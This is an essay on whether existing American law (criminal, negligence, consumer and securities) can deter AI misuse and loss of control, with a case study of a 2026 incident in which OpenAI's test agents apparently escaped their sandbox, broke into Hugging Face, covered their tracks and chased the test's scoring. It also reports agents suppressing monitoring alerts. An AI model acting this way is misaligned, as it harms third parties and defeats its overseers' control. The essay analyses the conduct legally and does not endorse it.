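John Chisholm makes a similar case for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) argues that thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more about AI than legislators who panic and write their early guesses into law. Chisholm would still accept a rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and tailor the remedy to it, which puts the burden of proof on those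 who want new rules. Otherwise he would wait for experience to reveal the gaps. Waiting works well for errors such as a chatbot misquoting a refund policy, but badly for a harm that nobody survives.

### Enforcing existing law alongside new rules

Lind opens his article by claiming that Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Joe Biden, have reached similar conclusions. They do share the premise that existing laws apply to AI. Khan wrote on X in September that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books", as Asianet Newsable reported. But in the passage Lind quotes, she also called for new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". In the same post, she suggested that rules from banking and utilities, such as official supervision and forced separation of business lines, could play a role in AI.

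Soon after Lind's article appeared, Khan wrote in an op-ed that "Congress will need to legislate". She wants lawmakers to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, breaking up the largest AI companies and independent supervision. Lind is right that Khan would start with existing law, but Khan does not think it adequate on its own. In her X post, Khan claimed that enforcers can already hold companies and their executives accountable, which a court can do after a disaster that the law failed to prevent.

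Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, takes much the same view in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She suspects that AI companies talk about catastrophe partly to get special treatment, including an exemption from antitrust law, a regulator of their own and pre-emption of state law. She would "radically strengthen" existing law and add safety statutes to it. She also wants private citizens and state attorneys general to have wide powers to sue, so that a company with too much influence over one federal agency would still face other enforcers.

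Her historical example supports the combination. Lawsuits over defective products forced manufacturers to disclose dangers, and the disclosures led to specific safety rules, such as those on seat belts. The lawsuits helped but were not enough, and many people died on the roads before the rules existed.

Although the Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank, its recent proposal puts it closer to the supporters of new legislation than to Trump and Lind. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, November 2026) proposes a narrow statute with a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and a judge's review before any shutdown. The reasoning is partly tactical, since a bill has to survive Trump's veto.

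Few of these writers rule out new law entirely. They disagree about how much to write and whether someone must first show a gap in existing law, so it matters what existing law covers. The laws below are American, though many countries have similar ones.

### Criminal law on weapons and hacking

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and a similar statute covers chemical weapons. Both also cover attempts and conspiracies, so the police can act before anyone falls ill. In 2014 a federal judge sentenced James Everett Dutschke to 25 years in prison for making ricin, a poison, and mailing it to President Barack Obama and two other officials. These statutes are the existing laws that most directly address misuse, and they apply whether or not the offender used AI. Their weakness is that an attacker who is prepared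 to die has little reason to fear prison.

Existing criminal laws do much less about a developer whose model helped with an attack than about the attacker. Prosecutors would normally have to show that the company knew of the plan and meant to assist it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided Islamic State merely by failing to keep its supporters off their services. A model that writes laboratory instructions for a terrorist contributes more than a website that hosts his posts, but the model's developer may know no more about him than the website's owner does.

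The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime, among other offences, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation to take information or do damage. Victims can also sue for some losses. The Act applies easily to a criminal who hacks with an AI system's help. It is less clear who is liable when the system hacks on its own initiative. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank thought it reasonable to assume that the developer, the person who instructed the system, or both would be liable, but left the courts to decide which.

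The case of Robert Morris is a useful precedent. In 1988, Morris, a graduate student, released a self-replicating program that spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. It held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage, so his loss of control over the program was no defence. But Morris did intend the access. If an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors need another basis for proving intent. According to Asianet Newsable, Khan says that some state attorneys general are exploring whether companies and executives could be criminally liable when their models are involved in crimes.

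### Negligence and product liability

Negligence is better suited to loss of control, because it does not require intent. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused an injury. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

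where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a $5 million test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected loss is $20 million, so a company that skips the test is negligent.

To apply the formula to extinction, a jury would have to choose between widely different estimates of the risk. The earlier figure for the lives of all Americans was $4.4 quadrillion. At the median answer to the latest AI Impacts survey, 10%, spread over a century as before, a precaution that removes 1% of the yearly risk is worth about $46 billion a year. At LeCun's estimate, it is worth less than $44 million a year. The jury would hear the case only after something had gone wrong on a smaller scale.

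Negligence can also cover misuse, but courts often hold that a third party's crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. Frontier developers may find it hard to deny that they should have foreseen such crimes, since several of them test whether their models can help with weapons and publish the results.

Chisholm notes that in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. This is the best-known negligence ruling about a chatbot, but it is a minor one, as the airline had to pay the passenger only about C$800. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a growing number of more serious suits alleging that the design of ChatGPT encouraged delusions and led to suicides and a homicide. Khan reports that judges have let several cases against AI companies past the first stage, so the claims are legally possible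 but not yet proven.

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, in some cases without proving carelessness. A defect can be a flawed design or a failure to warn. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. Megan Garcia brought one of the first cases to test this after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbot heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims about the app's design go ahead. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. The settlement ended the suit without a final ruling that other courts could follow.

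Product liability law generally applies to things that a company sells or supplies. A model that its developer uses only for its own research is not yet on the market, so claims over harm it causes would have to rely mainly on negligence.

Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The rule applies to both misuse and loss of control, but it does not make carelessness easier to prove. Its practical effect may be small, because judges might reject the defence anyway. The British Columbia tribunal had no such statute when it dismissed Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

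### Consumer protection and securities law

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before harm occurs. It can also ask a court for an injunction against a company that is about to break the law.

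Khan argued on X that a company may violate the Act if it ships AI tools without adequate measures to detect and stop rogue agents. If courts accept that reading, federal law already contains something close to a safety duty for AI systems on the market, which would cover both misuse and loss of control. This argument is the best evidence for the view that existing law can work before harm occurs, but it is about what the statute allows, and the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned other issues.

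In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The case concerned ordinary false advertising, so it tells us little about how the agency would handle a dangerous model.

The Act's effect also depends on who runs the agency. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a policy statement that the FTC has proposed under its present leadership. In it, the agency warns that companies may deceive consumers if they alter their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. Khan would use the Act's ban on deception to make developers add safeguards, while her successors propose to use the same ban against companies that follow some state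 rules.

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks and forbids them to mislead investors. Teachout believes this could keep dangerous products from being built. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can stop a share offering if the company hides a risk of catastrophe. If the company discloses the risk, she argues, investors will refuse to put up the money.

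The first half of her argument is sound, but the second is doubtful. The heads of leading AI companies have warned publicly about extinction since 2023, and investors have kept funding those companies. The SEC checks whether investors have the facts and has no general power to stop a risky business that describes itself honestly. Its AI cases have so far focused on "AI-washing", or false claims about the use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over such claims.

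These laws differ in who can use them and how early.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Earliest point |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons bans | Federal prosecutors | Attempt or conspiracy |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors; some victims | Attempt or conspiracy; for victims, after a loss |
| Negligence and product liability | Injured people or their families | Usually after an injury |
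| FTC Act | FTC (state attorneys general have similar state laws) | When injury is likely |
| Securities disclosure | SEC; investors | When a company offers shares or misleads investors |

None of them is much use against gradual displacement, since every step of it may be lawful.

### What these laws presuppose

All of these laws require a defendant, who is easy to identify when a large company runs its own model on its own computers. Identifying one is harder when the developer has published the model for anyone to download, several people have since modified it, and an unknown person has used it. A system that copied itself onto other people's machines might have no current operator, but its developer could still be a defendant if investigators could establish whose system it was.

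The claimant or prosecutor must also prove a state of mind or a breach of duty. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives an example that does not involve superintelligence. The founder of a start-up tells a team of AI agents to research a market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors, and does not supervise them. One agent produces optimistic forecasts that turn out to be false. A human employee who did this knowingly might be guilty of fraud, but the founder told no lies and the agent is not a legal person. The founder may have been careless, which is a different and usually lesser wrong.

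Kolt argues more broadly that law relies on human standards, such as the "reasonable person" in negligence and the "guilty mind" in criminal law. Courts have already stretched these standards to cover companies, treating them as defendants and attributing employees' knowledge to them, although Kolt calls the law's record with such powerful organisations mixed. Attributing knowledge this way works less well if no employee knew what the software was doing.

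Negligence avoids that problem, but to prove a breach, a claimant usually points to a precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system reliably, no such precaution may exist. The claimant could argue that the developer should not have built the system at all, but courts seldom condemn a whole line of business, especially when competitors do the same thing.

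Finally, most private claims require harm that has happened or is close. A person who asks a federal court to stop a training run must show that they face a concrete injury of their own that is imminent or a substantial risk. A 10% chance of extinction at some unknown date, shared equally with everyone else on Earth, would probably not qualify. Prosecutors and the FTC can act earlier, but they need a specific plot or a likely injury to consumers, and a general fear of where AI research is heading is not enough.

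### Designing AI systems to follow the law

Some legal scholars would address part of the problem by designing AI systems to comply with the law, even though the law gives those systems no duties of their own. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how to do this. In the simplest version, developers train a system to avoid any act that would be illegal if a human did it. Similarly, frontier AI laws in California and New York list among their risks conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.

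Other researchers want AI systems to use judges' methods of interpreting statutes, so that the systems can apply vague instructions sensibly to cases their developers did not foresee. Those methods might help with conflicting orders like the ones in Palisade's shutdown experiments.

This approach is attractive because it does not rely on punishment. Kolt gives three reasons why punishing AI agents may fail. Developers have little incentive to build in penalties that would cost them business, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and such a system may not respond to threats as people and companies do. He turns instead to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that many people follow rules, even when nobody is watching, because they accept them as standards for their own conduct.

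Nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that is disposed to obey the law, or how to confirm that it is. Researchers have written tests for insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright violations, and Kolt reports that telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes improves its results. As with other safety tests, a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A more capable system might also pass while breaking the law in ways its examiners could not spot.

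Developers also have no general duty to try to make their AI follow the law. Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, and Kolt points out that the January 2026 version does not include compliance with the law among its absolute limits. Amodei has said that all AI models could in principle have constitutions that begin with the same required section. Kolt suggests that the law could be that section, but a government would need a new advance rule to make every developer adopt it. The proposal therefore gives little support to those who want to rely on existing law instead of new rules. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" on safe behaviour and say that it does not replace the regulation of companies.

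Even perfect compliance with the law would not prevent some dangers. Kolt imagines billions of agents making rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive in total. AI systems may also come to shape the laws they are supposed to follow. A city in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American judges use it for research and to draft opinions. Officials could, possibly without breaking any law, come to rely on AI so heavily that people can no longer understand or change their own laws, which would be one form of gradual displacement.

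## Existing law applied to the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether existing law can deal with a loss of control. Most of the usual obstacles are absent, because OpenAI has plenty of money, ran the agents itself, and admits that they attacked another company. If existing law is hard to apply here, it will be harder to apply when nobody knows who ran the agents. Success here would be weaker evidence that existing law is enough, because the damage was modest and the victim could raise the alarm.

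### What the companies and investigators reported

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in an environment with no connection to the internet. They got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had told them to hack within the test, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

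Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Scripps News describes the agents as looking for the answer to the test, while METR concluded in its August report that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were using means that OpenAI had not approved to pursue a task that it had set.

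Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face then worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

The two offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that most closely match the facts are obtaining information through intentional unauthorised access and damaging a computer (§ 1030(a)(5)).

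Several elements look easy to prove. The Act protects practically any computer connected to the internet. Hugging Face had not authorized the agents' access, and the agents used stolen credentials. "Damage" includes any impairment of the integrity of data or a system, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anything stopped working.

It is harder to say who accessed the systems. A company can commit the offence but software cannot, and courts usually treat a program as the tool of whoever runs it. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But that substitution supplies a missing element of the offence, because an employee who broke into Hugging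 Face would know what he was doing, and a court could attribute his knowledge to OpenAI. The law does not recognise any such state of mind in an AI agent.

Intent is therefore the main obstacle. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

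There is some evidence of recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk. But recklessness may be of limited help with this problem, because only one of the damage offence's three forms mentions it.

| Provision | What the defendant must do | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intends the damage |
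| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Is reckless about the damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None required, but must cause both damage and loss |

Provision (B) requires intentional access and reckless damage. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network to read files and recklessly crashes it commits this offence, but someone who recklessly releases a program that then breaks into the network does not. Proof that OpenAI was reckless about containing its agents would therefore not be enough to establish (B). Provision (A) doesn't require access, but it does require intentional damage, and nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted to damage Hugging Face.

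The security technologist Bruce Schneier has compared the break-in with the Morris worm of 1988. In both cases, a program did far more than its maker expected. But Morris's conviction rested on his intent to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay in the test.

Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from the intended target to the actual victim. A man who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer, because his original aim was already criminal. OpenAI did intend hacking of some kind, but it was entitled to attack its own test targets, so a prosecutor would have no unlawful intent to transfer to the Hugging Face break-in.

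Repeated incidents may strengthen the case. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know its agents might behave this way. This is plausible for later break-ins, but knowing about a danger is different from intending the result. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Act's access offence to spare people who stumble into someone else's files. The failure rate also matters. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If it had run 100,000 tests, about one in 1,250 would have failed this way. OpenAI could then be nearly certain that some test would go wrong without expecting any particular test to do so.

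Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. They must prove the same violation, including intent. The Act expressly excludes claims over negligent software design, and a complaint that OpenAI built a leaky test environment comes close to that exclusion.

### British law and the Perplexity case

British law has the same problem. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence is making a computer do something with intent to secure unauthorised access to data. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about whether they impair a computer. Parliament added a third in 2015, which carries a life sentence in the worst cases. It covers acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious harm to human welfare, the economy or national security, so it could apply before a catastrophe. But for all three offences, prosecutors must prove that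 the defendant knew the access or act was unauthorised. They would also need a significant link to the United Kingdom.

American courts have begun to apply hacking law to AI agents, though in an easier kind of case than the Hugging Face break-in. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, on which a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026, Amazon objected to a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The dispute was largely about whose permission counts. Perplexity had built its agent to enter those accounts, so the ruling does not settle who is legally responsible when an agent enters a system its developer never chose.

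### Whether the hacking laws need amending

Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Bailey is less sure that an amendment would help, because laws like the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Congress could make it a crime to recklessly run any program that then breaks into a computer. That would be neutral, but it would also expose security researchers and small firms to prosecution for their mistakes. The AI Agent Accountability Act avoids some of that risk by creating civil liability instead.

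Delangue's statements have supported both camps. In August he said the legal code needed amending, and in September he said existing frameworks might suffice. These are compatible if he had different laws in mind, since someone could want a clearer hacking statute and still think consumer law is adequate. Neither camp should rely on him much, because he heads the company that was broken into, which has its own AI business, and because "might suffice" is a cautious phrase.

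### The suits and investigations

Civil law has a better chance, because several civil claims do not require that anyone intended the access. The table covers the main actions that followed the break-in or rely on it. It draws on International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, The Pulse of NH, Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, and Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026). The entry on the federal probe draws on Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

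| Action | Legal basis | What it seeks | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Public nuisance; Unfair Competition Law | Injunction, surrender of profits, civil penalties | Filed 16 November; no ruling as of 17 November |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | State hacking law, through the Unfair Competition Law | Order to keep agents out of others' systems and change development practices | Filed 29 September; OpenAI denies the claims |
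| Florida attorney general | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, design defect, failure to warn, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Temporary ban on developing models without outside approval; limits on ChatGPT | Motion filed 28 September; decision then pending |
| Alabama attorney general | Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer law | Documents and data | Subpoena issued 24 August; still unresolved on 18 September |
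| FTC | Presumably the FTC Act | Information on several AI companies | An official confirmed it on 30 September |

#### California

The California suit goes furthest in treating a loss of control as ordinary corporate carelessness. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, state lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". They allege that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it was testing, although it knew they behaved unpredictably, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. This is close to the view that AI does harm through the companies that run it. But the lawyers also quote a warning from OpenAI staff of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so they don't treat the larger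 danger as imaginary.

A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state does not need to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. It argues that unsafe testing puts anything connected to the internet at risk, and that this risk outweighs the value of such testing. Most of the public has so far suffered no harm, which makes the claim harder to prove. As evidence of a wider danger, the state points to the list of other incidents, which includes attacks on software repositories and on government databases abroad, and one in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. International Business Times UK cautions that OpenAI itself reported the 80 or so losses of control and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

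Courts disagree about how far to stretch nuisance law. In California, local governments used it in 2000 to sue paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021. A similar dispute over AI testing could outlast several generations of models, unless the judge grants an early injunction.

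The state's other claim, unfair competition, rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances of strict controls and constant oversight, which the complaint calls misleading. Such a claim may be easier to prove than a nuisance, because the court can compare what the company promised with what it did. But it protects the public less, because a company can stop misleading people by promising less, without improving its controls.

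The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Two defendants would owe about $400,000 if each of the 80 losses of control counted once, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents counted. The larger sum is 2.5% of the earlier $140 million estimate for a large training run. Penalties for misleading statements could be much larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, after a judge had counted its deceptive marketing communications one by one.

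The injunction could matter more than the fines. It would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Meta and Anthropic have disclosed unsanctioned actions by their own systems during cybersecurity tests. Pusateri's complaint is fair, because the order would bind only OpenAI, but it does little to show that OpenAI took enough care.

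#### The LASST suit

LASST relies on a California hacking statute that is broader than the federal one because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or *causes* it to be accessed. "Causes" fits a company whose software did the accessing. But the statute still requires the company to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI will presumably answer that it knew nothing about the break-in until Hugging Face contacted it.

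LASST cites AB 316, the California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, to counter the argument that the agents acted alone. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), on a little-known site, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI and "is thus responsible". The complaint may overstate what AB 316 does, because LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. If the judge lets AB 316 substitute for that proof, California will have a much stronger rule on autonomous hacking than Congress has written.

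LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. The hacking statute lets the owner or lessee of the computer sue, but Hugging Face is not taking part in the suit. LASST therefore uses the Unfair Competition Law, under which a private plaintiff who has lost money or property can challenge an unlawful business practice. It says it lost staff time because it had to explain the incident to regulators and the public. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument from a medical association that had diverted staff to counter an insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that a technology-safety group would explain technological dangers anyway. Pusateri calls the suit "completely without merit".

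#### Florida

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. The state had reviewed ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and its complaint concerned harm to ChatGPT's users. In September, Attorney General James Uthmeier also asked the court for a temporary injunction, citing the Hugging Face attack and an incident involving an Australian government website.

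The motion draws heavily on OpenAI's own words. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep control of them. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier called his motion a rare one that the defendants had "publicly endorsed". That argument is clever but not quite accurate, because OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry and Florida is asking for a restriction on one company.

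A judge may also ask how the order relates to the case. A temporary injunction normally protects people from the conduct in dispute until trial. Florida can easily connect its June complaint with a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors. Connecting it with the training of models nobody has yet used is harder, although the negligence and nuisance claims may be broad enough. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court, where Florida had filed it.

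#### Alabama and the FTC

Alabama is at an earlier stage. It has subpoenaed OpenAI for safety protocols, records of how the models behaved and an account of the damage. *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026) reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not handed over everything the state wanted.

The federal investigation covers Anthropic and other developers as well as OpenAI. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that the break-in did not originally prompt it. According to CyberScoop, the FTC could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developer. That would be the first serious test of Lina Khan's argument about rogue agents. The investigation may also end without a case.

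### How these cases could change the direction of development

Several of these enforcers are using existing law to slow AI down, even though people often present existing law as the alternative to rules that do so.

The clearest example is Florida's request to stop OpenAI from "developing any artificial intelligence models" without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In effect, a judge would use a consumer statute to impose an advance licensing rule on one company. Taken literally, the request is broader than most of the bills in Congress. It has no compute threshold, so it would cover a small spam filter as well as a frontier model. WLRN doesn't report who would approve the models or what standard they would have to meet.

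In August, Alabama and 14 other Republican-led states made a narrower demand in a letter to OpenAI. They told it to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it showed that it could run them responsibly. The letter is not a court order, but it shows that officials from President Trump's party are willing to interrupt frontier work under existing laws, which he prefers to new controls.

California's injunction would put conditions on development without stopping it. LASST's injunction is harder to classify. Its order to keep agents out of other people's computers would only restate existing law, but its changes to "unsafe AI development practices" could range from better logging to an end to some kinds of training.

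None of these orders would determine what the whole industry does, because an injunction binds the parties and OpenAI's competitors could carry on. The statute behind Florida's motion allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that one could govern model development elsewhere. California's position is stronger because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco. A judge in either state would also have to write technical requirements for one company from the evidence two opposing sides chose to present, and revise them as the models change.

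### Harm and disclosure came before enforcement

Alabama issued its subpoena 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Florida filed its motion after 69 days, LASST sued after 70 and California sued after 118. This is quick for litigation, but all four were responding to a break-in that had already happened and that a company had made public.

They could hardly have acted sooner, because they did not know enough. California says that OpenAI's agents took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. That incident was public by September, when Florida could cite it, but nobody could use it in June to prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself did not notice that attack until Hugging Face called.

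Investigators have some power to find out more. The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office after being subpoenaed. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports the state's complaint that most of the material it received was already public or redacted. A company under investigation has good legal reasons to reveal as little as possible. OpenAI may also come to know less about what its own agents do. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and in November that more capable models are harder to supervise.

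So far, OpenAI's own decisions have slowed its work more directly than any court. On 25 September, three days before Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, since OpenAI was already facing several. The company can end the pause when it is satisfied with its safeguards, but Florida wants someone else to make that decision.

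Supporters of existing law can still draw some encouragement from the episode. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and officials in several states treated it as one. If dangerous failures usually start small and are discovered, courts could force improvements before anything much worse happens. The break-in fits that pattern, partly because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it. This approach would fail if the first serious loss of control went unnoticed or did damage that no court order could repair.

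## Judging whether liability can deter a catastrophe

The officials and groups that sued OpenAI acted after the harm, but liability should have most of its effect earlier, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It will pay for any test that costs less than the damages it expects the test to avoid, and no official has to tell it which tests to run. Without the prospect of liability, the developer and its customers keep most of the benefit of a more capable model while strangers bear much of the risk.

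Few people dispute this reasoning for ordinary accidents, but it is harder to apply to a loss that exceeds the value of any company or leaves nobody alive to collect damages.

### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with rules set in advance in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

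The best argument for liability in AI is that developers know more about their systems than a regulator, which would have to catch up. They have the models, the logs and the staff who understand them. Their advantage is smaller for extreme harm, which nobody has observed. OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated its own models, and it learned of the July attack from the victim. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

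Liability deters less when developers cannot pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued for it. The worst losses would exceed any developer's assets. Victims may not know which model contributed to their injury, and after the worst disasters no victims may be left alive to sue.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, since courts get involved only when someone is hurt, whereas inspectors have to check everyone. But the saving is small when there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, rather than millions of drivers. Other companies also learn less from lawsuits than one might expect. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce findings of fact or precedents.

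Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Extreme AI harm looks more like those hazards than like a typical accident. But in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators know too little about risks and liability deters less when injurers escape suit or cannot pay.

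### A loss larger than the company

Consider a developer worth $1.4 trillion, about the valuation at which OpenAI was seeking new money in September 2026, according to Reuters. Suppose that its next model has a 1% chance of causing the $4.4 quadrillion loss from the earlier break-even calculation, and that $10 billion of safety work would halve that chance. The gain to society is

0.5% × $4.4 quadrillion = $22 trillion.

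The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected saving is only

0.5% × $1.4 trillion = $7 billion.

The company therefore declines to spend the $10 billion. A lower estimate of the catastrophe's cost would not change its decision. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of human extinction at $487 trillion to $600 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, society would gain about $2.4 trillion from the work the company refuses to do.

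This result assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careful. A negligence rule would give the company a stronger reason to do the safety work, because a careful company owes nothing under it. Spending the $10 billion would then protect the company from the whole 1% chance of ruin, an expected loss of $14 billion. But this works only if the company expects a court to treat that particular safety work as reasonable care and to discover that it was missing. If the work cost $15 billion, the company would decline to do it under either rule.

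Both calculations overstate how well liability would deter a catastrophe. The $4.4 quadrillion represents the lives of all Americans, so most of the claimants would be dead, and there might be no American court to hear the survivors. After human extinction there would be no lawsuits, so preventing extinction would not reduce a developer's expected damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that governments could not pay for such a loss either.

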